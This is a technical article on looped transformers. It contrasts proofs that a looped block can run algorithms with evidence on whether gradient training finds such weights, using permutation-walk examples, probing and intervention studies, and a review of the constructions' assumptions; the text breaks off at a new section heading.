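# Whether Gradient Training Finds the Algorithms That Looped Transformers Can Provably Run

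## Looped transformers and what an existence proof claims

A looped transformer is a neural network that applies one block of layers repeatedly, using the same weights each time. In an ordinary transformer, the kind behind current large language models, each layer has its own weights. Dehghani and colleagues introduced the looped form in 2019 as the Universal Transformer. According to *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026), the idea then received little attention until strong results from recent models with billions of parameters renewed interest in it.

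Theorists like looped transformers because a loop resembles a program. Many have proved that, with suitable weights, the loop runs some step-by-step algorithm exactly. These proofs don't establish whether training ever finds those weights, and much less is known about that.

### From tokens to a loop

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens are word fragments in a language model, and digits or node names in the small experiments that dominate this literature. An embedding step turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. Together these vectors form the hidden state, and each layer turns one hidden state into another of the same shape.

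A layer has two parts. Attention, the first part, moves information between positions. From the vector at each position, the layer computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying with three weight matrices. Position $i$ compares its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every position it can see, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}$$

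The layer then adds the weighted sum of values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, to the vector already at position $i$. Attention is therefore a soft look-up, in which the query describes the information to look for and the keys describe what the other positions contain. The second part, a small feed-forward network, acts on each position separately and can apply rules such as "if this entry is on, switch that one off". One or more layers in sequence make a block. After the last block, a linear readout converts the vector at the answer position into a score for each possible token.

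Write $F$ for a whole block and $h_0$ for the embedded input. The loop is then

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t), \qquad t = 0, 1, \dots, T-1,$$

and the model reads its answer from $h_T$. The number $T$ is the loop count. An untied transformer of the same depth would use $T$ different blocks $F_1, \dots, F_T$. In the experiments by Sesodia and colleagues, a four-layer block looped eight times has 3.22 million parameters, against 25.72 million for an untied transformer with 32 layers. The saving is in storage only, since the computer still has to execute every loop.

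Some designs depart from this plain form. Sesodia and colleagues add a learned vector that marks the loop number. Others feed the original input back in at every loop, or loop only the middle layers and put ordinary layers before and after them. In the plain form, only the hidden state can differ from one loop to the next, so it has to carry all the information about how far the computation has got.

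Adding depth by looping a layer can greatly improve performance. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained models to add up to 32 three-digit numbers. On 32 numbers, a single layer scored 0.0% when applied once and 99.6% when looped 12 times. An untied 12-layer model scored 100%.

### How training picks the weights

Training starts from an initialization, normally small random weights. A loss function measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct token. The gradient of the loss is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent takes repeated small steps the other way:

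$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples. The outcome can depend on the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data, so experimenters repeat a run with several seeds. Convergence proofs usually study gradient flow on the population loss, which is simpler. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, and the population loss averages over the whole data distribution, as if data were unlimited.

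A looped transformer applies the same weights $T$ times, so the gradient is a sum of $T$ terms, one for each loop, and the term for an early loop passes back through all the later ones. Under final-answer supervision, the loss depends only on the output after the last loop. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* that such a loss does not favour any particular sequence of intermediate states. Intermediate supervision adds loss terms for the results of earlier steps, which requires knowing what those results should be.

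The loss also covers only the training distribution, the kinds of inputs that the examples come from. Researchers often care about harder inputs, such as longer sums or longer paths than any in training. Two settings of the weights can have the same training loss but give completely different outputs on these harder inputs, and the gradient does not favor either one. With a looped transformer, the tester must also choose the loop count at test time, $T_{\text{test}}$, which need not equal the count in training, $T_{\text{train}}$.

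### A walk along a permutation

A small example task uses $N$ nodes and a permutation $\pi$, which assigns each node exactly one successor. The input lists the edges $v \to \pi(v)$ in shuffled order, then gives a start node $s$ and a number of steps $H$. The answer is $\pi^H(s)$, the node reached after following $H$ edges. Sesodia et al. and Wu et al. both use versions of this task because the correct node at every intermediate step is known, so an experimenter can look for it inside the model.

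Wu and colleagues write each edge as three tokens: a marker, the source and the destination. The query at the end takes four more, for a marker, the start node, the number of steps and a slot for the answer. With an opening marker, a graph of eight nodes comes to 29 tokens. A block of two layers is enough to walk it, and one can design the weights by hand:

1. In the first layer, each destination token attends to the token just before it and copies the source. It now holds a pair $(v, \pi(v))$. The answer slot, if it is still empty, copies $s$ and $H$ from the query.
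2. In the second layer, the answer slot uses its current node $c$ as the query, and each pair offers its source as the key. The only match is the pair $(c, \pi(c))$, so attention brings back $\pi(c)$.
3. The feed-forward part writes $\pi(c)$ over $c$ and lowers the count of remaining steps by one. If the count is already zero, it changes nothing.

The look-up in the second layer is never exact. If the matching key scores $\beta$ and the other 28 tokens score zero, the match receives weight $e^\beta/(e^\beta + 28)$, which is about 0.9987 for $\beta = 10$. The feed-forward part can round away the resulting error, and a careful proof has to show that such errors do not build up over the loops.

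This example uses the cycle $0 \to 3 \to 6 \to 1 \to 4 \to 7 \to 2 \to 5 \to 0$, with start node 2 and $H = 5$. The table gives the state of the answer slot after each loop. Its last column shows another hand-designed block, which is identical except that it keeps no count and advances on every loop.

| After loop | Node, block with a count | Steps left | Node, block without a count |
|---|---|---|---|
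| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | **1** | 0 | **1** |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both blocks take one step per loop and reach the right answer, node 1, at the fifth loop. The block with a count is correct for every $T \geq 5$, while the other is correct at $T = 5$ but wrong at $T = 6$. After eight loops, the second block is back at the start because the cycle has eight nodes. If training always sets $T = H$, the two blocks have the same loss on every example, and only a test with a different loop count can distinguish them. Other solutions are possible. A block could take two steps per loop, or walk backwards where that is shorter. Later sections discuss which of these solutions training produces.

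### The two claims

The argument above is a construction, if a small and informal one: it describes weights with which the loop solves the task. Written out, a construction for problems of size up to $n$ establishes that

$$\exists\, \theta \;\; \forall x \text{ of size} \leq n: \quad f_{\theta,T}(x) = y(x),$$

where $f_{\theta,T}$ is the model with weights $\theta$ looped $T$ times and $y(x)$ is the correct answer. The size limit is real even in the toy case, since the hidden vector must have room for a distinct code for each node and for the count.

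A learnability claim has a different form. It fixes an initialization, a training procedure, a number of examples $m$ and a number of steps $k$, and establishes that the weights $\hat\theta$ that come out satisfy

$$\Pr\big[\text{error of } f_{\hat\theta,T} \text{ on distribution } D \leq \varepsilon\big] \geq 1 - \delta.$$

The probability is over the random initialization and the random data. A construction involves neither, and it does not show how many examples or training steps would lead to $\theta$, or whether any number would.

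If the first claim is false, training cannot learn the task exactly, because no weights solve it. Proving the claim rules out only that explanation for a failed run. A small error on $D$ does not imply that the model is correct on every instance up to size $n$, because $\hat\theta$ may rely on a regularity that holds in $D$ but not elsewhere. A learnability result therefore applies only to the distribution it was proved for, unless a further argument shows that the trained weights carry out the algorithm.

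The best-known construction for loops is by Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*. They give explicit weights for a nine-layer block that, when looped, emulates a computer with a single instruction (subtract one number from another, then jump to another line if the result is zero or less). That instruction is enough for universal computation, so in principle the loop can run any program its input has room for. They warn, however, that their way of choosing weights "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained". In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) still observed that many papers describe what transformers can express and few ask whether training can learn it.

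Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, state both an existence claim and a learnability claim for one model. Each input contains $n$ example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ from a hidden linear rule, plus a new $x$ whose $y$ the model must predict. The existence claim is their first proposition, which they take from earlier work. It shows that, for certain weights, each loop performs one step of gradient descent on the example pairs, so the model fits the rule as it processes the input. This gradient descent is the algorithm to be learned, and it is separate from the training that adjusts the weights. The learnability claim is their convergence theorem, which shows that gradient flow on the population loss brings the loss below a target $\xi$ in a time that grows, for a fixed loop count $T$, like $(1/\xi)^{(T-1)/T}$.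 This holds for targets down to a floor that shrinks as $n$ grows.

The second result requires far more assumptions. Gatmiry and colleagues drop the softmax from attention, restrict the trainable weights to a single matrix, and draw the inputs from a standard Gaussian. The theorem bounds training time but not the number of examples needed, because it uses the population loss.

Training can fail even when an architecture can solve the task. On the permutation walk with 16 nodes, Sesodia and colleagues trained an untied 32-layer transformer with five seeds at each learning rate, and counted a seed as solving the task if it reached at least 80% accuracy at every number of steps from 1 to 15. No seed solved it at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, but four did at $3 \times 10^{-4}$. The architecture was the same, so weights that solve the task existed in both cases. The looped model with a four-layer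 block and eight loops solved it in all five seeds at both of these rates, but in only one of five at $10^{-4}$. A theorem about what these networks can express would not distinguish the successful runs from the failed ones.

### Why it matters for extra loops

Much of the appeal of looping is that a model could train with a few loops on easy problems, then run more loops on hard ones. A hand-designed block that takes one step per loop supports this idea, since a 12-step walk needs 12 loops and no new weights. A trained block can do the same only if it has learned a step that still works when repeated more times than in training. Most constructions concern a fixed loop count, however, and *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that the expressivity results it reviews do not address whether extra loops at test time solve problems harder than those in training.

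Running a trained model for more loops than it was trained with sometimes improves its results. Gatmiry and colleagues trained models with only two or five loops on the regression task, and the loss kept falling as they ran those models for more loops, including on inputs with a different covariance from the training data. In other cases the benefit is narrow. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a block trained with three loops on paths of four vertices to decide whether vertices are connected. It recovers paths of 16 vertices exactly with six loops, but fails with fewer or more.

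Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, measured a similar rise and fall on a task where the model must output the running product of a sequence of permutations. For sequences of length 32, one group of small models scored 69% at eight loops, roughly the number used in training for that length. Their score rose to 97% at 16 loops, then fell to 78% at 48, a late decline that researchers call overthinking.

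The random seed also matters here. On binary addition, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that some looped runs stay accurate far beyond the training lengths while others collapse soon after them. The standard deviation of accuracy on the longer inputs was 0.122 for models whose loop count matched the input length, compared with at most 0.009 for ordinary transformers, which all failed on those inputs in much the same way. Since some looped runs found weights that extrapolate, such weights evidently exist for this architecture, which the collapsed runs also used.

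## What it means for a trained loop to have learned an algorithm

The statement that a loop "learned the algorithm" can make any of four claims. From weak to strong, they are:

1. Accuracy: the model is right on held-out inputs, meaning new draws from the training distribution.
2. Transfer: the model is right on inputs that are longer than any in training, or that come from a different distribution.
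3. Loop use: on inputs too hard for the training loop count, the model does better when the tester runs more loops.
4. Execution: the states between loops hold the algorithm's intermediate results, and later loops compute from them.

The first three claims concern only inputs, outputs and loop counts. A claim that the loop executes an algorithm also has to specify which algorithm, because different algorithms for the same task have different intermediate results.

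### Five solutions to one walk

The permutation walk shows how these claims can disagree. Take a cycle of 16 nodes with $\pi(v) = v + 5 \pmod{16}$, a start node of 3 and $H = 8$. The answer is node 11. Suppose training uses only single cycles of 16 nodes, always requests eight steps and always runs eight loops. At least five kinds of solution give node 11 on this input.

The hand-designed block with a count takes one step per loop. With an extra layer, the answer slot can take two steps per loop by doing two look-ups. A third block walks backward. Its answer slot finds the pair whose destination is the current node and copies that pair's source. On a cycle of 16 nodes, $16 - H$ steps backward lead to the same node as $H$ steps forward. A memorizing model matches the whole input to a training example and outputs the stored answer.

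The fifth solution is pointer doubling, a standard technique in parallel computing. Every node $v$ has a pointer $p(v)$, which at first leads one step ahead, so $p(v) = \pi(v)$. In each loop all nodes update their pointers at once:

$$p(v) \leftarrow p(p(v)).$$

Each loop follows every pointer twice, which doubles its stride, so after $t$ loops $p = \pi^{2^t}$. After three loops each pointer spans eight steps, and the answer slot reads the start node's pointer with one more look-up. The block must stop doubling at a stride of eight, because a fourth doubling would give a stride of 16, which on this cycle leads every node back to itself.

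The table lists the node each solution has reached from node 3 after each loop. For pointer doubling, this is the target of node 3's pointer. The entries for memorization apply if this input occurred in training.

| After loop | One step per loop | Two steps per loop | Pointer doubling | Backward walk | Memorized answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 13 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| 2 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
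| 3 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| 5 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 6 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| 7 | 6 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 8 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

All five give the correct answer at the eighth loop. Eight steps are half the cycle, so the forward and backward walks are equally long, but they share only the start and the answer.

Each claim needs a test. The accuracy test uses eight steps on new 16-node cycles. The transfer test splits the 16 nodes into a cycle of 5 and a cycle of 11, again with $H = 8$ and eight loops. The loop-use test uses 12 steps on a 16-node cycle and compares eight loops with more. The hand-designed blocks have codes for every count up to 15. For execution, the named algorithm is the forward walk, one step at a time.

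| Solution | Accuracy | Transfer | Loop use at $H = 12$ | Execution of the forward walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step per loop | Yes | Yes | Yes: wrong at 8 loops, right from 12 | Yes |
| Two steps per loop | Yes | Yes | No gain: already right after 6 | In part: every second node |
| Pointer doubling | Yes | Yes | No gain: already right after 4 | No: only strides of 2, 4 and 8 |
| Backward walk | Yes | No | No gain: already right after 4 | No: visits the other nodes |
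| Memorized answers | No | No | No | No |

A model that only memorized its training prompts would fail even the accuracy test on 16 nodes, which can form $15!$ different cycles, about 1.3 trillion. Sesodia and colleagues trained each model on 12 million prompts, so a new cycle has roughly one chance in 100,000 of having occurred in training. The accuracy test is much weaker on small problems, because four nodes allow only 24 combinations of cycle and start node, and a model could pass by storing them all.

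The backward walk passes the accuracy test only because of a regularity in the training data. The forward and backward routes differ by $H + (16 - H) = 16$ steps, so they end at the same node exactly when the cycle's length divides 16. On cycles of 5 and 11 nodes, the backward block gives wrong answers. The loop-use test is also misleading for this block, because a request for 12 steps takes only four loops, while a request for four steps takes 12. Which inputs are hard depends on the solution, so a tester who ranks difficulty by $H$ would have the order reversed.

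Sesodia and colleagues used linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained to predict a quantity from the hidden state, to find out which way a trained model walks. They scored each probe by its accuracy minus that of a control probe fitted to shuffled labels. At $H = 12$, in a two-layer block looped 16 times, the scores for the twelve forward nodes peaked between 0.92 and 0.96, while those for the three nodes on the backward route peaked at 0.29. That model walked forward even though the backward route was shorter. They checked only one training run.

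### Correct solutions that look like failures

Pointer doubling fails the execution test in the table, but it would be odd to conclude that a model that uses it has learned no algorithm. It gives the right answer on every permutation, including split ones, and needs far fewer loops than the one-step walk. When $H$ is not a power of two, the answer slot adds up strides ($12 = 4 + 8$), so four loops cover every $H$ up to 15. If the test had named pointer doubling as the algorithm, this block would have passed and the one-step walk would have failed.

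Training can find something close to a constructed algorithm, at least in untied transformers. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied k-hop induction heads, a task in which the model must make $k$ hops, each from a token to the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence. They gave a construction with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, then trained models with two to six layers on up to 16 hops. Six layers handled up to 16 hops, five layers up to 8, and four layers up to 4, matching the depths in the construction.

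The attention patterns in the trained models also resembled doubling, though not perfectly. In the construction, layers two to six attend 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops back. In a trained six-layer model on 16 hops, the closest matches for those layers were 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back.

Other trained models solve similar tasks serially. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) used interventions to study language models answering k-hop questions, and found that the models look up the hops one after another through the layers. Changing the first entity in the chain had its strongest effect in the first layer, and changing the second had its main effect in layers two and three.

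A model's attention mask can also rule out pointer doubling. In a decoder-only transformer, such as those Sesodia and colleagues trained, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. If the edge list is in random order, half the edges come before the edge that continues their path, so their tokens cannot look up their next pointer. A serial walk is still possible because the answer slot comes last and can attend to every edge. The task of Sanford and colleagues avoids the problem because every hop leads to an earlier position.

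Fast solutions also leave loops idle. In the example, pointer doubling has its answer by the fourth loop, and the remaining loops change nothing. A block with enough layers could even do all eight look-ups in its first loop and then hold the answer. Extra loops would then bring no gain, but only because the model already gets the test inputs right. Zhang and colleagues found idle loops of this kind in models trained on parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones) with more loops than the solution needed. A fair test of loop use therefore needs inputs that the model gets wrong at the training loop count.

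### Evidence for loop use and execution

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) trained recurrent networks, the wider family of models that reapply one module, on easy problems and then ran them for more iterations on harder ones. According to *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024), the problems were prefix sums (running totals of bits), mazes and chess puzzles, and the extra iterations allowed the networks to solve harder instances. The 2021 tests scored the output from the iteration with the highest confidence, so a network could succeed even if overthinking in later iterations made its answer wrong.

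Claims of transfer should state the range over which they hold. Zhang and colleagues trained looped transformers on prefix sums of 32-bit strings. One of their runs made no errors on the 128-bit test strings but made at least one error on every 256-bit string.

*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence of execution. The model must simulate a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine that emits a symbol at each transition. The input lists the machine's transitions and then a sequence of actions, and the model must report the state and the output after each action. In models trained on up to 32 actions with one loop per action, the result for action $k$ first became correct at loop $k$.

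To test whether the model uses these results, Zhou and colleagues paired inputs that had the same machine and the same actions after the eighth, but were in different states after the eighth action. They copied the hidden vector at position 8, after loop 8, from one run into the other. If later loops compute from this vector, the second run should continue as the first one did. It matched the first run on all 24 remaining actions, in all 237 pairs where the swap should have changed the results, and in each of ten models.

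When the same kind of model was trained on final answers, it was right on all 32-action inputs at loop 32, but on 61% at loop 33 and 22% at loop 64. It executed the algorithm step by step but did not keep the result when run for longer. The four claims are ordered by how much they assert about the inside of the model, but a stronger claim does not guarantee the weaker ones.

Executing an algorithm requires both holding intermediate results and using them. In another group of models, trained to keep their answers, Zhou and colleagues froze each position's hidden vector at the loop where its answer first became readable. Accuracy on the last action fell from 100% to 4.1%, but freezing the vectors two loops later brought it back to 99.8%. The early vectors already contained the right answers, but later positions could not compute from them, so reading a correct intermediate result from a state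 does not establish that the state is ready for use. Zhou and colleagues did not identify the cause, but suggest that the vector may also carry information about timing or order.

A probe's failure to decode intermediate steps does not prove that a model skips them. One of Sesodia and colleagues' looped models answered 99% of eight-step queries correctly, although their probes could not decode the nodes at steps 2 to 7 at any loop. The model may have found the answer another way, or stored those nodes in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

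### Kinds of solution

The solutions differ in what each loop does, which affects how many loops they need as inputs grow. A serial algorithm completes steps in order, so its loop count is proportional to the number of steps. Completing two steps per loop halves the count, but it still grows linearly. A parallel algorithm such as pointer doubling combines partial results at many positions at once, and its loop count grows with the logarithm of the input length.

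In refinement, each loop improves an approximate answer rather than completing a discrete step. This continues until the state reaches a fixed point, a state $h^*$ with $F(h^*) = h^*$, which further loops don't change. If every loop cuts the error by a factor $\rho < 1$, reducing the error to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its initial value takes about $\ln(1/\varepsilon) / \ln(1/\rho)$ loops, or about ten for $\rho = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The gradient descent that looped models can run on regression examples is a form of refinement. A serial walk that stops at its answer also ends at a fixed point, so the final state doesn't distinguish it from refinement. Zhang and colleagues instead classify trained looped models by how the number of loops until the output settles grows with input length. It grows in proportion to length for serial algorithms, logarithmically for parallel ones,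 and not at all for shortcuts or pure refinement.

A shortcut gives the right outputs on the training distribution without carrying out the intended steps. Theorists who study automata also use the word for exact solutions of fixed depth, so a shortcut can be correct on every input. The first definition, taken literally, would include pointer doubling, so it helps to class parallel algorithms separately.

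A heuristic is a shortcut that relies on a correlation and fails where the correlation breaks. Each prompt used by Sesodia and colleagues asks five queries with the same number of steps. Two queries can share a start node, so a model could use the shortcut of copying an earlier answer. On the last query, copying scores about 0.36, against 0.06 for always writing the same node. Copying cannot work on the first query, which they used to score trained models. The backward walk falls between categories. It operates serially, but its fixed 16 is right only because of how the training cycles were drawn.

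### Why final answers leave the choice open

Because final-answer supervision scores only the last output, the states $h_1, \dots, h_{T-1}$ affect the loss only through $h_T$. Any weights that give the right answer on every training input can bring the loss as close to zero as desired by scaling up the output scores. This holds for the first four solutions in the tables when data is unlimited, and also for memorization when the training set is finite. Something other than the loss value must therefore determine which solution training finds, such as the initialization, the architecture or the path that gradient descent takes.

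Runs that differ only in their random seed end up with different solutions. Wu and colleagues trained twelve models on walks of up to eight steps, scoring only the output of the eighth loop. They then tested each model on eight-step walks around ten-node cycles and recorded its most frequent prediction after every loop. In five models, this prediction advanced one node per loop. In two, it advanced two nodes per loop for four loops, reaching the answer, and then stayed there. The other five were irregular. In one, the prediction moved one node in total over the first five loops, then jumped seven nodes forward in the sixth, which on a ten-node cycle is the same as moving three nodes backward.

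Training on final answers alone can determine the intermediate steps if it covers every shorter input with a matching loop count. Zhou and colleagues scored only the last action, but trained on every length from 1 to 32 and ran one loop per action. In their model, later actions cannot affect earlier positions, so the computation for action 5 is the same whether the input stops there or continues. The answer to a five-action input is therefore also a label for loop 5 of every longer input that begins with it. The permutation walk does not guarantee this. Its query includes the number of steps $H$, so a block can compute differently for five steps and for eight.

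A loss that rules out many wrong solutions can still leave enough of them to make transfer unlikely. *DART* (2026), which proposes a training method for recurrent models, identifies a severe imbalance between valid and invalid solutions as a key obstacle to transferring an algorithm from easy problems to hard ones.

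## Assumptions in the constructions that training may not satisfy

A model trained on final answers could learn many different solutions. A construction fully specifies one of them, and its designers choose the weights, the input layout and often the number of loops to make the proof work. Ordinary training may not reproduce any of these choices.

### Three constructions

Giannou and colleagues divide the input of their one-instruction computer into a scratchpad, a memory and a list of commands. A program counter in the scratchpad holds the address of the current command. In each loop, the block copies that command into the scratchpad, executes it on two numbers from memory and writes the result back. It then updates the counter and rounds off its errors.

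Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2024), in *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers*, gave weights with which a looped transformer runs several classical graph algorithms, including Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, which repeatedly picks the nearest unvisited node. The block for Dijkstra's algorithm has 17 layers, and its size does not grow with the graph. One row of the hidden state holds global variables such as the current node, and each node has its own row for its distance and flags. The graph is stored outside the token sequence in an adjacency matrix, a grid of numbers that records which nodes share an edge. Special attention heads multiply the attention weights by this matrix.

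Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, studied two problems that transformers of fixed depth cannot solve at every input length, under standard conjectures in complexity theory. One is recognizing regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite-state machine can accept. The other is graph connectivity, which asks whether a path leads from vertex $s$ to vertex $t$. Their connectivity block computes, for every pair $(i,j)$, whether a path of at most $2^\ell$ edges joins them. Each loop doubles the reach:

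$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \exists k: \; B_\ell(i,k) \wedge B_\ell(k,j)$$

This resembles pointer doubling, and $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ loops are enough for $n$ vertices.

| Assumption | Giannou and colleagues | Back de Luca and Fountoulakis | Merrill and Sabharwal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Softmax with a large multiplier | Hardmax (all weight on the top score) | The limit of infinitely sharp softmax |
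| Large constants | A constant $C$ that switches writing on and off | $\Omega$ for branching, $1/\varepsilon$ for comparisons | The attention multiplier, infinite in the limit |
| Position codes | Binary, one entry of ±1 per bit | Evenly spaced points on a circle | Any code that marks the first position |
| Workspace | Scratchpad, memory and commands in the input | One column per variable, graph in special heads | Cells cleared between loops, $n^3$ blank tokens for connectivity |
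| Precision | Integers of $N$ bits, with rounding in every loop | Fine enough for the smallest angle and for $\varepsilon$ | On the order of $\log n$ bits |
| Loop count | One per instruction, until an end command | Until a termination flag turns on | $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$, set from the input size |

### Sharp attention

All three constructions use attention to fetch one item from one place. Softmax does this only approximately, as in the permutation walk. In general, if the right token's score exceeds every other score by at least $D$, then among $n$ tokens it receives a weight of at least

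$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-D}}.$$

Keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ therefore requires $D \geq \ln\frac{(n-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$. For $n = 1000$ and an error of 0.1%, $D$ must be at least about 13.8. The required gap grows slowly with $n$, reaching about 20.7 for a million tokens, but a network with a fixed gap eventually fails. With $D = 13.8$ and a million tokens, the right token may get only about half the weight.

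Ordinary training starts with small weights, so the attention scores are nearly equal and each of 1000 tokens receives about 0.1% of the attention. The loss then rewards sharper look-ups only as far as they help on the training inputs, so it doesn't reward the extra sharpness that longer inputs need.

The proof by Giannou and colleagues still holds when softmax replaces hard attention. They multiply the scores by at least $\log(n^3/\epsilon)$, about 27.6 for $n = 1000$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, then round away the remaining error. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis use hardmax in their theorems. They note that softmax would work if its temperature (the number that divides the scores) depended on the graph size, which could limit the simulation further.

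Merrill and Sabharwal's proof is more sensitive to small errors from softmax. Their layers normalize every value they read, so a layer that reads a single number $z$ on its own receives only its sign. The construction uses this to test whether two quantities are equal by checking whether their difference is exactly zero. If softmax leaves a difference of $10^{-9}$ where there should be none, normalization turns it into 1. Extending the theorem to softmax would require equality tests that tolerate small errors.

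### Errors over many loops

A 0.1% error is harmless in one look-up, but a loop feeds its output back into its input. Suppose each loop adds a new error $\delta$ and multiplies the error already in the state by a factor $a$:

$$e_{t+1} = a\, e_t + \delta.$$

The same factor governs training. The gradient term for an early loop undergoes the same multiplications on its way back through the later ones, so over 100 loops it changes by a factor of $a^{100}$. (In a real network $a$ is a matrix, and different directions in the state grow or shrink at different rates.) With $\delta = 0.001$:

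| Factor $a$ | Error after 100 loops | Change in the gradient signal over 100 loops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.010 | × 0.00003 |
| 1 | 0.1 | × 1 |
| 1.05 | 2.6 | × 130 |
| 1.1 | 138 | × 14,000 |

A loop that shrinks its errors also shrinks the gradient to its early steps. Constructions take this to the extreme. For example, Giannou and colleagues end each loop by passing every stored bit through a function that is flat around −1, 0 and 1. Any bit that is off by less than 0.5 comes out exact, so errors never build up, however many loops the program takes. But where the function is flat, its slope is zero, so a small change to an early state doesn't affect the answer, and no gradient passes back through the state.

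Sharp attention has small gradients, which do no harm at the constructed weights because nothing there needs to change. They are a problem when attention is sharp but points to the wrong token. The derivative of a token's attention weight $\alpha$ with respect to its own score is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when $\alpha = 0.5$. If a wrong token's score is 13.8 higher than the scores of 999 others, including the right token, then the right token has a weight of about one in a million and an equally small derivative. Gradient descent would correct this mistake extremely slowly.

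The properties that make a construction reliable also weaken the training signal. This doesn't prove that training fails, because the shared block still receives gradient from its last loop.

### Large constants

Continuous functions can only approximate the jumps in a program, such as "if" and "less than". Back de Luca and Fountoulakis choose between two values $c_0$ and $c_1$ with a flag $\gamma$ that is 0 or 1:

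$$\text{if-else}(c_1, c_0, \gamma) = \phi(c_0 - \gamma\Omega) + \phi(c_1 - (1-\gamma)\Omega)$$

Here $\phi$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and both values are positive (the full version has extra terms for negative ones). The constant $\Omega$ must be at least as large as any value that can occur, so that after it is subtracted, the ReLU always outputs zero for the unwanted branch. $\Omega$ therefore limits the size of problem the block can handle.

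The tests used $\Omega = 10^5$. If $c_0 = 7$ and $c_1 = 3$, the result is 7 when the flag $\gamma$ is 0 and 3 when it is 1. But if the flag is 0.0001 instead of 0, the first term becomes $\phi(7 - 10^5 \cdot 0.0001) = \phi(7 - 10) = 0$ and the second is also zero, so the result is 0 instead of 7. The tested version therefore rounds its flags between steps. With rounding and a softmax temperature of $10^{-7}$, the hand-set weights scored 100% on a standard benchmark without any training, including on test graphs of 64 nodes.

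Such constants are far from the small random weights that training starts with, and weight decay, a common setting, works against them by shrinking the weights at every step. Gradient descent can still move towards very large weights. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (Wu, Zhang and Cao, 2026) proves for a simplified looped model that the algorithm emerges only as two coefficients grow without limit. They grow like the fourth root of the number of training steps, so making them ten times larger takes 10,000 times as many steps.

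### Positions, workspace and precision

In a construction, a pointer is the position code of the item to fetch, so the codes must be exact and easy to tell apart. Giannou and colleagues write each position in binary with entries of ±1. A code's matching score against itself is then at least 2 higher than against any other code, at any length, but the codes need $\log_2 n$ entries. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis use only two numbers per node, the sine and cosine of an angle. Their test setting of 0.01 radians between neighbours leaves room for 628 nodes. A node's score against its neighbour is only 0.00005 below its score against itself, so the scores must be multiplied by about 276,000 to reach a gap of 13.8.

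Training usually has only general-purpose position codes, or a learned table with no trained entries for positions beyond the longest training input. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof avoids assuming a specialized code. It requires only that the code distinguish the first position from the rest, because the layers work out the other positions by counting.

Their construction needs much more precision in return. It stores an integer $z$ as the vector $(z, 1, -z, -1)$, rescaled to a fixed length. With this encoding, a query for position 1000 scores 2 against its own key and only about $10^{-12}$ less against the key for position 999. Separating the two scores takes about 40 bits, which the paper's assumption of $c \log n$ bits allows. In the 32-bit arithmetic common on graphics processors, neighbouring numbers near 2 are about $10^{-7}$ apart, so the scores would be indistinguishable. A different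 encoding might avoid the problem, but the proof would have to change too.

The constructions also use a hand-designed workspace. A transformer layer adds its output to the hidden state, so an old value remains until some layer subtracts it. An untied transformer can leave old values in cells that later layers don't use, but a looped block writes to the same cells every time. In Merrill and Sabharwal's routine for dividing integers, the seventh and last layer clears the workspace. A trained block has to learn where to store values and how to erase them. If it removes only 99.9% of an old value, the rest adds to the error of the next loop.

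The proof of their connectivity theorem also relies on blank tokens in the input, where the block stores its intermediate results for each triple $(i,k,j)$. A graph of 64 vertices has 4,096 entries in its adjacency matrix and needs 262,144 blanks. The construction by Back de Luca and Fountoulakis likewise depends on heads that an ordinary transformer lacks.

### A loop count for each input

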